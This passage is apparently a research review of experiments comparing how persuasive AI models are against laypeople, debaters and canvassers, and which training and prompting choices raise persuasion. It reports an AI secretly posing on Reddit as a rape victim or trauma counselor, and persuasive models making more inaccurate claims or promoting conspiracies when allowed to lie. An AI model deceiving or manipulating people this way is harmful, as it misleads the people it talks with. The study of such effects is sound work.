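In paid work, many of the obstacles appear before the model starts or after it has finished. For example, a model that prepares monthly accounts for small firms may not have been told that one customer always pays three weeks late and that the firm accepts this. It can't confirm a payment without access to the bank account, which the owner may reasonably refuse to give. And if the tax authority finds an error, it will pursue the owner or the accountant who signed the return, so the accountant rechecks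 everything.

These delays limit how much a model can speed up a job. Let w be the share of the job's total time taken by the part a model can do. Even if the model does that part instantly, the whole job gets faster by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − w). If an insurance claim takes 20 working days and the writing takes one of them, w is 0.05 and the claim gets about 5% faster. To gain more, the insurer has to shorten the other 19 days, for example by letting junior staff approve small claims without waiting for a manager. A model can suggest this change, but someone at the insurer has to agree to it.

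People who direct AI agents can limit how much the agents get done. In the talk that *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarizes, Karpathy said, "I feel like I'm becoming a bottleneck". He still had to work out what was worth building and why, and he could only take in information so fast. This happened in programming, where models are strongest, so better automatic checks alone won't remove this bottleneck.

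### Few serious attempts and cautious experiments

People who consider these special strengths have one main reply to the evidence from everyday life, which is that few organizations have used these systems seriously yet. Campaigns bought AI-generated advertisements, but only a few tried chatbots that talk with voters. According to Linch, until June 2026 published studies had tested only models from 2024 and 2025, so a campaign manager planning for the midterms had little evidence about the newest ones.

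AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremist groups using AI to expand their recruitment, and of state-linked actors using it to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. The IT workers' case involves both persuasion and economic productivity, since they have to persuade an employer to hire them before they can earn a salary. AISI cautions that we can't judge from such examples how effective the AI was.

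The other reply is that experiments understate what models can do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o, both based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had the model write arguments and paid contractors to rate them. Their ratings put the model at about the 78th percentile of human writers. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran the model on the forum, where it reached the 98th percentile. Some of its accounts pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counselor. Linch considers the Zurich study unethical but more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow research ethics.

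Better elicitation may not explain the whole gap between the two results, because contractors rated arguments in one test and forum users decided whether their own minds had changed in the other. The forum users had also asked strangers to argue with them, so the Zurich result does little to answer Simon's point about attention.

The reply about deployment will become weaker if large effects still don't appear while the systems stay cheap and widely available, because advertisers and campaigns have strong reasons to try them.

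### Where the three views disagree

| Question | Advantage view | Feedback view | Bottleneck view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models beat skilled people? | Yes, or they soon will | Mainly in short tasks that are easy to score | Often in tests, less often when people can walk away |
| Why do they do well? | Human text, human ratings, breadth and speed | Developers found something they could measure and trained on it | Tests provide the attention, trust and background that are scarce elsewhere |
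| Do the effects leave the experiment? | Yes, once people use the systems seriously | Where the training score matches the real goal | Mostly not yet |
| Do good deliverables become economic output? | Yes, because customers pay for them | Where someone can check the work cheaply | Only when firms reorganize around them |
| How do the two skills rank against a model's others? | Near the top | Below mathematics and code | The skills may rank high even if their effects are small |

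Forecasts of AI's persuasiveness depend on why it succeeds. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead over expert humans to how quickly it can supply large amounts of information, an advantage that should last as long as people are willing to read. If Tomaino is right, part of AI's persuasiveness comes from listeners' belief that arguing with it is pointless, and that part could fade as they learn otherwise.

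Linch still considers persuasion one of the most important AI capabilities to worry about, but now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

The three views don't settle whether deception makes a persuader more powerful. In *Persuasion as Market Making*, Binder (2026) argues that most persuasion works by showing people true evidence that something is in their interest, and that an AI could become superhuman at it just by being very good at finding arrangements that benefit both sides. Linch considered GPT-4o's readiness to lie on Reddit more telling than its percentile. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models with permission to lie could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to use only accurate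 information made them much worse at promoting the theories. Falsehoods evidently help to persuade people of a false claim, but a persuader with a good case may not need them.

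## Whether models out-persuade people in conversation

As of the end of 2025, experiments comparing language models with human persuaders showed almost no difference on average. By mid-2026, a single team had run four new experiments in which AI was clearly more persuasive than champion debaters and professional fundraisers. However, those conversations were typed, and the AI lost its lead over the debaters when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did.

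### Early comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) averaged the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants in total, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favor, measured by Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples. An effect of that size would move the average person less than one place in a line of 100. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.09.

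The individual results differed far more than chance would explain. The seven studies made 12 comparisons. Seven of these tested a single message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old models. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, the models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. But they warn that the analysis may fit noise, because it estimates the effects of several factors from only 12 results. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average doesn't cover later models.

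Two of the seven studies had given early signs of an advantage. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported on 900 people who took part in short typed debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without the details the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

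GPT-4 with personal details was more persuasive than people, but tailoring its arguments to each person may not have been the reason. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error in the comparison between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them. The corrected difference was no longer statistically significant.

In many early comparisons, the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid theirs for success. Participants took a ten-question quiz and were paid for correct answers, while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them by chat toward a particular answer, right or wrong. They chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a person. Claude's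 influence faded over the course of the quiz, while the humans' did not. A model's lead in one short conversation might therefore shrink when someone deals with it repeatedly, especially if some of its advice turns out to be wrong.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The paid persuaders in the quiz were ordinary members of an online research panel. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against much more skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. They preregistered each experiment, recording the design and planned analysis before collecting data, so they could not later pick the analysis with the most striking result. They published the results in June 2026 and have since revised the paper.

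The first three experiments measured changes in political attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy stances, such as keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money. Software then randomly matched them with a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control chat, in which ChatGPT-4o talked about a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Conversations with persuaders typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants could leave after the second turn. Afterward, participants rated the stance again. Comparing the results with the control chat removes any change caused by chatting with an AI or answering the same questions twice.

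The AI persuaders ranged from ChatGPT-4o to newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were instructed to focus on providing information, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had identified as the most effective strategy.

The human persuaders included random laypeople, who were a representative sample of the UK members of a research panel. To find the best amateurs, the researchers held a three-week elimination tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

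| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
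| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, plus about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice; 16 hours of paid preparation in all; 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Persuaders' pay per conversation depended on how they did relative to the AI. In every group except the random laypeople, the best four also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters chose the ten stances by voting for the ones they expected to be able to argue best.

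The AI still won every comparison, though the elite debaters achieved nearly two-thirds of its effect. The AI led on all ten stances, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the stance than among those who already leaned toward it, perhaps partly because the latter had less room to move.

An average could hide a few people who are as persuasive as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. But the debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, too few to measure one person precisely, so the statistical model pulls individual estimates toward the group's average. Without this adjustment, three persuaders appeared significantly better than the AI, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance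 alone. It is fair to conclude that such people are rare, though some may exist.

### What happened when the AI had to write like a person

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by improving the humans and, separately, by restricting the AI.

To improve the humans, they gave 43 returning debaters a coaching tool and two four-hour sessions to use it. The debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see which of their own past conversations had changed someone's mind. They could also stop at any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there. Afterward they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over them was 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 after coaching. (The table gives 4.6 for the uncoached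 debaters because that figure pools the AI's results from three experiments.)

The restricted AI had to match the debaters' typical message length and response time, about 51 words and 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, even though it used the same models, knowledge and general strategy.

The difference in throughput is very large. In the first experiment, debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Over six turns, this comes to:

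Debater: 6 × 54 = 324 words, after 6 × 95 = 570 seconds of waiting

AI: 6 × 294 = 1,764 words, after less than 6 seconds of waiting

The AI therefore delivered 5.4 times as much text as the debaters. Someone chatting with a debater spent nine and a half minutes waiting for replies that take a minute or two to read. The AI's replies would take over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute, with almost no waiting.

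Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text persuaded people mainly because it contained more facts. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but these ratings fell only about half as much. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims tended to change people's minds more.

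The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. The coached debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 claims, which implies that they went from roughly 3 per conversation to fewer than 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and only tied with them. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better, or were better at things that have little to do with facts. The experiment also changed message length and speed together, so it's unclear which mattered more. In the earlier debates, Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than people did, but with personal details it still beat them.

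Some features of the chat software probably added to the AI's lead. Human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply, and nobody could copy and paste, a rule meant to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations. A campaign worker answering messages from voters can normally paste in a prepared paragraph about the state pension and edit it. A debater with a good library of such paragraphs might narrow the AI's lead, but the coaching did not allow for this.

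The model's lead when unrestricted still matters in practice, since nobody using a chatbot would slow it down. But the result gives little reason to think that current models have discovered arguments that skilled people can't match. Their advantage seems to come more from broad knowledge and the ability to write thousands of words a minute.

### A donation of up to one pound

The fourth experiment tested whether the lead extended from opinions to behavior. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The control group again had a non-political chat. The canvassers knew the cause well, since the firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, an approach that had also worked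 in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which measured actions such as signing petitions.

Hackenburg and colleagues initially reported that the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1) came partly from more people donating, a difference of 6 percentage points, and partly from donors giving larger amounts.

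Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, since 17.2 divided by 6.4 is about 2.7. This ratio is much less certain than the lead in pence, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from almost nothing to 12.8 pence. Dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any large multiple.

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. People from the donation experiment received another £1, typically four and a half months after their conversation, which no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. In the other experiments, most people had talked with their persuader five to ten months earlier. The effects on their opinions had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

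### How far the result extends

Other teams have found similar advantages on different tasks. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot promoting the better fund increased the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also influenced the choice, but significantly less. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven leading models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. This is a weaker test of the models against people, because an advertisement can't answer questions, but it compares the models with something campaigns use.

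The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were UK adults paid about £12 an hour to take part. Payment kept them in the conversation whether their partner was a human or an AI, which makes the comparison fairer in one respect. It may also have favored the AI, because paid participants are more likely to read 1,764 words about the pension age, while an unpaid voter might prefer the debater's 324. The AI's lead could therefore be smaller among people who are free to stop reading, and the total persuasive effect could be much smaller, as in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with registered US voters. The results also come from one country, though the AI led in nearly all the demographic and political groups examined.

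The ten policy stances suit a persuader who knows many public facts. Much has been written about immigration and assisted dying, and a model can draw on it immediately. The debaters' defeat is more convincing because they chose the stances, but it doesn't show what would happen in a dispute over closing a particular school or which of two colleagues to promote, where only the people involved may know the most useful facts. The persuaders and their audiences were also strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, such as a doctor writing to a patient.

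The donation experiment shows that the AI could affect a real choice, though the choice cost participants very little. They had just received the £1 and could lose nothing else. Someone asked to give £20 a month from their salary has more reason to think it over, and might care more about who is asking. The experiment is evidence that AI can beat canvassers at getting small, immediate gifts in a chat, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of larger or repeated gifts.

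The canvassers were also working outside their usual medium, since they normally talk to people in person, where they can see a frown, change their tone or hold out a leaflet. In the typed conversations they moved opinions by 6.9 points, slightly less than the 7.2 points of the tournament winners, who had no professional experience. Thousands of conversations may have taught the canvassers little about changing political opinions, but it seems more likely that much of what they had learned doesn't work in text. The 5.9-point lead therefore doesn't show how models compare with professional canvassers working in person. Debaters normally speak too, but their skill at assembling facts and arguments probably carries over to text better.

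Participants also didn't know when they were talking with an AI, which may matter because many companies will have to tell people or will choose to. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling written messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. But in a 2019 phone sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, an AI caller's success rate fell by 80% when it disclosed at the start that it was an AI.

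### Spoken conversation

Speech would remove much of the AI's speed advantage. At an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54 words. The AI would have to speak at a similar rate to be understood, so its 294 words would take about two minutes. If the AI leads only because it produces words faster, a skilled person should roughly tie with it in a spoken conversation. If the AI still won, it would have some other advantage. The person might even win, because people can also use their voice and, in person, their presence. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that this would help much, since studies of political messages have found video only slightly more persuasive than text.

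Recent experiments show that AI can change people's minds by voice, but they don't include human persuaders for comparison. In *The AI's Poker Face*, a study of 616 people in the UK, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had participants talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The model moved opinions toward whichever side it had to maintain, though more strongly when that side was pro-feminist. It had no instructions to persuade, and its replies had to be short. Conversations averaged about 1,310 words across both speakers, fewer than the AI alone would write in six turns of the typed experiments. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice agents with people as sparse.

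*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a spoken test in which an AI changed opinions more than control conversations did. Only 24 people took part, and they could read a transcript as they talked. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,300 people talked by phone with AI agents about political topics, but it compared male-sounding AI voices with female-sounding ones. Neither experiment tested AI against a person face to face.

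In an older study, human callers far outperformed AI callers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, examined calls from a Chinese lender to borrowers who had missed a payment. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first days and others to human callers throughout. On the first call that borrowers answered, those who spoke with the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those who spoke with a human. By the fifth day, the AI had collected less than the humans, and the difference equaled 12% of the overdue balances. Humans then took over the AI's borrowers, and most of the gap closed within weeks, but a small part remained a year later.

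The AI callers received their main upgrade in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and their conversations were shorter and less varied than the humans'. A current model would probably handle the calls much better, so we can't infer much about today's AI from the size of the gap. Borrowers were less likely to keep a promise they had made to the AI. One explanation Choi and colleagues suggest is that people feel they owe a machine less, which could still be true with a fluent model. Tomaino's experiments suggested that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI. People might therefore agree more readily with an AI than with a person, but be less likely to follow through when it costs them money.

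## What makes a model persuasive, and whether stronger models persuade more

Researchers can learn more about what makes a model persuasive by changing one thing about it at a time. A contest between a model and a person doesn't show why the model wins, because the two differ in so many ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier project that Hackenburg also led, tested such changes in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants had about 91,000 conversations with 19 language models, which argued for 707 positions on political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Software randomly chose which model each person talked with, which persuasion strategy its instructions described, and whether it received information about the person. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

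A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their contest between AI and human persuaders after a longer interval and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

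### Size, training, instructions and personal details

| Change to the model | Gain, in points | Effect without the change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in pre-training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o, March 2025 compared with August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A reward model that chooses replies, in open-source models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A reward model that chooses replies, in commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
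| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The largest model had an estimated 64,000 times the pre-training compute of the smallest. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points on average, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The gain was similar among models that the researchers had given identical chat training. Among commercial models, which developers post-train in different and undisclosed ways, it was only 0.32 points and could have been zero. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

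The researchers' own estimates allow a comparison between more compute and better post-training, starting from a leading model that moves opinions by 10.6 points:

Ten times the compute: 10.6 + 1.59 ≈ 12.2 points

A hundred times the compute: 10.6 + 3.19 ≈ 13.8 points

A post-training gain like GPT-4o's: 10.6 + 3.50 = 14.1 points

To gain 3.50 points from compute alone, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute (10^(3.50 ÷ 1.59)). Given the uncertainty in the 1.59 figure, the multiple could be between about 44 and 1,900. The comparison favors post-training somewhat, because 3.50 was the largest such gap the researchers found, while 1.59 is an average. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed what it changed between the two versions, so nobody outside the company knows whether a developer could repeat the gain.

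The instructions described eight approaches, several from research on human persuasion. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. "Moral reframing", which connects a policy to the listener's values, and "deep canvassing", which starts by drawing out the listener's views, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. People may use these techniques better than models do.

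The gains overlap when combined. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose settings it predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the shift was 26.1 points.

### How a reward model chooses replies

The preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 past conversations, for which the researchers knew how far each person's opinion had moved. This reward model learned to predict, from a conversation up to a certain point, how persuaded the person would be at the end. In each new conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at every turn, and the software sent only the one the reward model scored highest.

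Suppose a woman discussing the minimum wage writes that her sister's café would have to lay people off. The persuading model could reply with employment figures, a story about a struggling cleaner, or a question about what the café pays now. If the reward model predicts that these would leave her agreement at 52, 47 and 49, she receives the employment figures. The process repeats after each answer, so over seven turns with 12 candidates each, the persuading model writes 84 replies and she sees seven. The persuading model doesn't learn from this, since its weights stay the same.

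Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

The result is some evidence against the feedback view. A change in someone's opinion is a noisy score, but 56,283 nine-minute conversations were enough to learn from. At the $20 an hour that Barnes assumed, they would cost about $170,000, which many political campaigns could afford. However, the method helped least where models were already strong.

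Training the open-source models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had a smaller effect, adding 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, however, imitation helped and the final stage of preference training added almost nothing.

The models' different starting points may explain this. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B modified to refuse far fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text until they trained it on conspiracy websites. Training it to imitate good arguments then raised the average change in attitude from 0.103 to 0.178 on their scale, a 73% increase, but from a very low base. The models in the larger study could already hold a persuasive conversation, so they had less to learn by imitation. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the imitation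 training, so they added little new information. The experiment was not preregistered, and the effect of training depended on people's initial opinions, which makes the averages less reliable.

### Whether facts do the persuading

Levers proposes that the main cause of persuasion was information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. If a model writes that a bus scheme costs £40 million a year, that Leeds tried one in 2019, and that a decent country looks after its pensioners, the first two statements count and the third doesn't. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

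Telling models to provide information produced the most claims and the largest shifts in opinion. Under this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

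The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so we know that asking these models for information made them more persuasive. The claims themselves may not have been the cause, since the same instructions could also have made the replies longer or more confident. The reward model's results also suggest that other things matter, because it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would explain about 0.35 of its 2.3-point gain.

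Removing the facts is a more direct test. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had GPT-4 talk with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed. When the model offered evidence against the theory, as in the standard conversation, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When it had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Telling it to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that facts and arguments matter, although forbidding the model to use them could also have made it a worse conversationalist in other ways.

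It is less clear that more facts always make a model more persuasive. In another version of the experiment, the model kept its replies as short as possible, which halved their length and cut the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.30 points per claim, the persuasive effect should have fallen by about 2.6 points, but the estimate rose by 2.7, with an interval from a 1.5-point decrease to a 6.9-point increase. Perhaps the model left out its least relevant claims. When the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 25 fewer claims and its effect fell by 4.2 points, or 0.17 per claim. Both results suggest that a model's first few facts persuade people more than later ones.

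The instructions to provide information don't make every model more persuasive, either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reused them in November 2025 with newer models, which argued about the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured how many more people took the model's side than in a control group.

| Model | Told only to persuade, in percentage points | Told to use information, in percentage points |
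|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instructions made no clear difference on average across the models. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate the tactics used in 4,790 conversations. Citing named sources and numbers was not associated with changes in opinion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest association. These results are correlational, and a model may suggest a petition because the person has already been persuaded.

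Information density therefore explains well why some models of early 2025 were more persuasive than others, but it is a less reliable guide to making a newer model more persuasive.

### What happened to the truth

A version of GPT-4o that could search the web also rated the accuracy of each claim in the Levers study, and its ratings agreed well with the fact-checkers'. It rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Choosing replies with a reward model lowered the open-source models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Imitation training, which did little for persuasion, raised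 accuracy by 4.9 points.

In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive settings, models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims and 16 accurate ones, compared with about one inaccurate claim and five accurate ones in the average condition.

The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it reliably knows. Telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

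Accuracy doesn't seem to help a persuader much either. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Some newer models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, which suggests developers can improve accuracy if they choose to.

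### Less arguing back

A model's persuasiveness may come partly from the listener's belief that it is an AI. In experiments by Tomaino and Jung, people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI. The conversations were about matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies under the same instructions, even when participants believed they were talking to a person, so the quality of the arguments could not explain the difference. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI either can't hold an opinion or has a fixed one.

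This mechanism can operate alongside the effect of information. It probably explains little of the AI's lead over debaters, because nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. But a model could also discourage people from arguing back by writing so much, so quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible. However, opinions that people haven't thought through tend not to last, so the researchers would then expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans', and it didn't.

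Other experiments are harder to reconcile with Tomaino's account. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people became more critical of arguments in a debate when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. Costello and colleagues presented one version of their conversations as a debate with the AI, which should have encouraged people to argue. They detected no loss of persuasion, but their experiment could have missed a loss smaller than about half the effect.

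It may matter more whether people know that the AI is meant to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing an AI's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In Costello and colleagues' version of this test, the estimated loss was 1.8 points and could have been due to chance. A voter who knows that a campaign runs the chatbot has more reason to be suspicious than someone deciding when to exercise.

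### Whether newer models persuade more

Models have become much better at other tasks since early 2025, but the evidence that they have become more persuasive is modest. In the first two experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues' later contest, AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the best unmodified model in the Levers study. However, the AI in the contest was always instructed to use information, while the 11.8 is an average over all eight strategies. Those instructions added about 2 points compared with the basic ones, which could account for the whole difference. The later conversations were also longer and covered only ten issues.

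*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gives one reason to expect some improvement. The researchers reused a persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the Levers study with a newer model, which made 2.0 checkable claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the original study. They think the newer model is the most likely reason for the increase, but they did not run the old models alongside it, and the original average includes many small models.

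*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* comes closer to comparing model generations. It tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models in August 2025 and newer versions in November, with Grok 4 in both rounds. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 percentage points to 6.0 and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9, while GPT went from 1.0 behind to 3.8 ahead. All three changes favor the newer versions, but each has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. The task also changed, from arguing only against a higher minimum wage in August to arguing both sides in November. The differences between developers were more consistent, with Claude the most persuasive overall in both rounds and Grok the least.

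The Levers study found no sign of a ceiling, because a curve that could level off predicted the results no better than a straight line. But the straight line still means diminishing returns, since each further 1.6 points requires ten times as much compute as the last.

The strongest evidence for the advantage view is that commercial models moved opinions by nearly 10 points without any persuasion training by the researchers, drawing on the broad knowledge that the view emphasizes. The view has less support as a forecast, because much larger or more capable models are only slightly more persuasive. Larger gains have come from changes in post-training and instructions, and these changes don't work equally well on every model.

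### Personal targeting

Many people fear that AI will exploit their personal information to persuade them. Simon notes that this worry has recurred since the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm associated with claims of targeted political messaging in 2016. The Levers study tested three ways of tailoring arguments. One gave the model each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Another trained the persuading model on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, ideology and party. The third trained the reward model on the same kind of data. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

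Tailoring can only help much if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose one argument for a housing policy moves renters by 9 points and homeowners by 8, while another moves renters by 8 and homeowners by 9. With equal numbers of each, sending everyone the same argument gives an average of 8.5 points, and matching the arguments to the groups gives 9. If the effects were 14 and 3 instead of 9 and 8, matching would raise the average from 8.5 to 14. The small measured gain suggests that responses are closer to the first case. An untailored conversation also adapts to each person, because the model answers the objections they raise.

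Smaller studies found broadly similar results. In experiments with GPT-4 on immigration and school policy, Argyle et al. (2025) found no evidence that tailored messages persuaded people much more than a generic one. Dalmiere and colleagues gave GPT-4 a profile of each reader, but its texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones. Salvi and colleagues reported the best-known evidence on the other side, an 81.2% increase in odds, but that figure combines the effect of the personal details with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4.

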